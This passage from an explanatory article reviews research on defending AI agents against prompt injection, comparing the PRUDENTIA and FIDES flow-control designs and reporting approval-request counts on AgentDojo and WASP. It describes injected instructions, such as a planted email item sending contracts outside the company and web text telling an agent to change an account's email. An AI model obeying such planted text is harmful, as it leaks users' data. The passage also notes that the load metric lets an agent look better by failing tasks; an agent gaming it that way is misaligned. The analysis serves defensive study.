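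Endorsement saves the most work on long lists, but it is also riskiest there. Suppose an attacker adds an eleventh item to the list, telling the agent to send the company's contracts to an outside address. If the user approves each call separately, she sees this call and the address before the agent sends anything. With endorsement, she sees the item only if she reads the whole email carefully, and once she endorses the email, the agent can carry out the item without asking again.

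The endorsement also removes the protection for secrets, because the FIDES policies let a trusted call send a message to anyone. The contracts can now go to someone who isn't allowed to see them. The user meant to approve ten chores, but she approved every instruction in the email, including any she overlooked or that her screen didn't show.

She may still be safer if she reads one request carefully than if she skims eleven. A third option, which PRUDENTIA doesn't offer, would be to open the list without endorsement and show her all eleven calls on one screen. This would work only when no call depends on the result of an earlier one.

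### Counting the requests

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. HITL load (for "human in the loop") is the total number of times the agent needs a person's approval or endorsement, added up over the tasks it completes. TCR@k is the task completion rate with at most *k* requests per task:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k requests ÷ all tasks

An agent that completes three of four tasks, using 0, 1 and 10 requests to a person, has a load of 11. It completes 25 percent of the tasks with no requests, 50 percent with at most one each and 75 percent with at most ten each. If the agent instead makes one request to have the third task's whole ten-item list endorsed, its load falls to 2 and it completes 75 percent of the tasks with at most one request each.

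The load excludes tasks the agent fails. The researchers argue that a user would soon stop an agent that was getting nowhere, and they observed that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting forbidden calls. But a real user would have to answer some of the resulting approval requests before giving up. Excluding failed tasks also means an agent can get a lower load by failing the tasks that need approval.

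### Were earlier comparisons fair?

Kolluri and colleagues use these measures to challenge how earlier studies calculated the usefulness lost to flow rules. Those studies compared a protected agent that could not get a person's approval for any action with an undefended agent that could do anything without approval. Six of the eight researchers had also worked on FIDES, so the objection applies to their own earlier results.

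They argue that in practice, agents such as OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot ask for confirmation before consequential actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for coding agents in scientific computing. The agents can read freely and edit files in the user's own project, but they must ask before they submit a workflow or write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where an unprompted write could change the agent's own permissions. The developers have not let any type of action run in the mode that needs no confirmation.

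Whether FIDES completes more tasks than the simple agent depends on whether a person is there to answer the simple agent's requests. In the new AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50.3 percent of tasks without asking anyone. The simple agent completed 72.2 percent, 22 points more, when it could ask as often as it needed. It completed only 28.0 percent, 22 points fewer than FIDES, when it had to ask before every consequential call and nobody was there to answer.

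FIDES loses that lead as soon as the user answers one request per task, because the simple agent then completes 63.1 percent of tasks and FIDES 54.6 percent. The old comparison is also still the right one for people who run agents with confirmations switched off. They have no interruptions to save, so they would only be trading completed tasks for security.

### Results on AgentDojo

The tests used the same policies as the earlier FIDES study, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. With o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, the agents scored as follows:

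| Agent | Requests in total | Completed with no requests | Completed with at most one | Completed with any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% |
| Simple agent with flow rules | 32.4 | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% |
| PRUDENTIA | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Flow rules alone removed a third of the requests without changing the number of tasks the simple agent completed. Some consequential calls can be shown to be safe under the rules, for instance because the agent hasn't read anything untrusted yet, so nobody has to approve them. Hiding data in variables removed many more requests. With o3-mini, the share of tasks completed with no requests rose by 11.2 points with the rules and 14.6 with FIDES. The paper's text gives these gains as 9.7 and 10.7 points, which are the figures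 for another model, o4-mini.

PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Requests, FIDES | Requests, PRUDENTIA | No requests needed, FIDES | No requests needed, PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

GPT-4o did worse on both measures with PRUDENTIA than with FIDES, so the paper's claim that PRUDENTIA consistently beats FIDES holds only for the reasoning models. Even with o3-mini, the difference in the number of requests is within the variation between runs.

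GPT-5 gained the most. With PRUDENTIA it completed 80.0 percent of the tasks, including 72.7 percent without asking anyone. The second figure is close to the 79 percent of AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues classify as data independent. The other seven or so tasks it completed took about one request each. With the same model, the simple agent completed 72.3 percent of the tasks and needed 52 requests.

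FIDES's request load rose as the models improved, because the load counts only completed tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about six tasks that needed a person's help, and with GPT-5 about 21.

Planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, the average banking task cost 0.4 cents for the simple agent with flow rules, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA. The average travel task cost 1.1, 3.3 and 6.3 cents respectively. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs. Even so, a few cents is a small price if it saves a person from an interruption.

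### Browsing with WASP

WASP is a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. It has simulated copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion site. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, but the page contains text meant to divert it, such as an instruction to change the account's email address before commenting. WASP has 48 test cases on GitLab and 36 on Reddit.

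PRUDENTIA receives a text description of each page, with the posts hidden in variables and the buttons and text boxes visible. It needs a trusted context to click, type or open a page. The table gives the range over four OpenAI models:

| Site and agent | Attacks that diverted the agent | Requests per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, simple agent | 14.6–29.2% | 2.9–3.7 | 62.5–72.9% |
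| GitLab, PRUDENTIA | 0% | 0 | 72.9–85.4% |
| Reddit, simple agent | 36.1–61.1% | 1.0–1.7 | 25.0–47.2% |
| Reddit, PRUDENTIA | 0% | 0 | 50.0–63.9% |

The simple agent needed many approvals because every click counts as a consequential action. PRUDENTIA completed more tasks in seven of the eight combinations of site and model because the planted text no longer distracted it. In the eighth, it completed the same number.

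WASP is the easiest case for flow rules because all its tasks are data independent. Kolluri and colleagues note that FIDES performs about as well on it.

### Do people judge requests well?

No real users took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every request in a task the agent completed and stop every call that an injection caused. The results measure how often an agent has to ask, but not whether people answer correctly.

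An agent that isn't allowed to ask the user for approval blocks any malicious call that breaks the policy. If it can ask, the same call appears on the user's screen, and she can approve it. The security of a task that needs her approval therefore depends on her judgment, while tasks completed without requests keep the original guarantee.

People may not judge these requests well. Kolluri and colleagues discuss confirmation fatigue, citing research on how people tire of security decisions and how clinicians respond to software alerts. Microsoft also claims that routine approval makes people less vigilant, but offers no measurements. In an older example, some of the operators who released files between military networks began approving everything.

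Even an attentive user may lack the information she needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that what makes an action harmful may not be visible in the action itself. A request to share a spreadsheet with a supplier looks harmless unless the user knows that the agent pasted salaries into it three steps earlier. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which people rarely noticed when someone used a compromised agent to deceive them. In another 2026 study it cites, supervising an agent that worked through a graphical interface helped people avoid manipulative designs but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

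These findings make it plausible that people would decide better if an agent asked them 7 times instead of 52, but they don't show how much better. Researchers could measure this by mixing planted attacks with ordinary requests and recording how often real users approve the attacks. If people approve out of habit no matter how rarely an agent asks, fewer requests would save time without making the remaining answers safer.

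Labels could make each request easier to judge. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from and whether its source is trusted, and Microsoft's sample policy already lists who would gain access. An attacker can't alter these labels but may have written the text that appears next to them, so the design of the screen also matters, which the researchers left for later work.

Even perfect labels would not eliminate all approval requests, because flow rules can replace approvals that guard against attackers but not those that guard against the model's own mistakes. If an agent sometimes picks the wrong file to delete, a user who wants to catch those mistakes will still have to check every deletion.
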